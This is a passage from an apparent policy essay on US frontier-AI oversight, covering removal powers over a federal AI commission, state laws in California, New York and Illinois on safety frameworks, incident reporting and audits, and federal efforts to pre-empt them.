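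The ruling seriously weakens proposals for an independent federal AI commission. If the commission could write rules and bring cases, as the FTC can, a president could dismiss its members for reaching an unwelcome conclusion about a favoured company. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress would be more likely to keep its independence, though Congress could still close it in an ordinary budget vote, as it did with OTA. Such a body could warn the public that a model is dangerous, but it could not order anyone to act.

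### State laws as a backup

Three states have passed laws that would still bind the largest developers if a president closed every federal AI office. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time and will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

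State officials answer to governors and state legislatures, so the dismissals of 2025 didn't affect them. California's motor-vehicle department could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 without federal permission. The ten-team calculation assumes this kind of separation, which federal agencies under one president don't really have.

The state laws would replace only part of what a federal hub does. They require companies to produce documentation and, in Illinois, to hire auditors, but they don't give the states a laboratory. State officials could catch a company that broke its own published framework, but without technical staff they would struggle to judge whether the framework was any good. Few state staff would have the clearances that weapons tests require. California sends its incident reports to its emergency services office, and New York is placing oversight in its financial regulator,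 so both will need to put specialists inside existing agencies.

The federal government may also weaken these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one. Axios reported in June that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had been pressing for an override. The draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give CAISI its $100 million, also contained an override, which most Democrats considered too broad.

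A deal that traded the state laws for a stronger federal hub might appeal to both sides, since companies would face one set of rules and the hub would finally have proper funding. But it would also make American oversight of frontier developers depend on one yearly budget decision, and a later Congress could defund CAISI as an earlier one defunded OTA.
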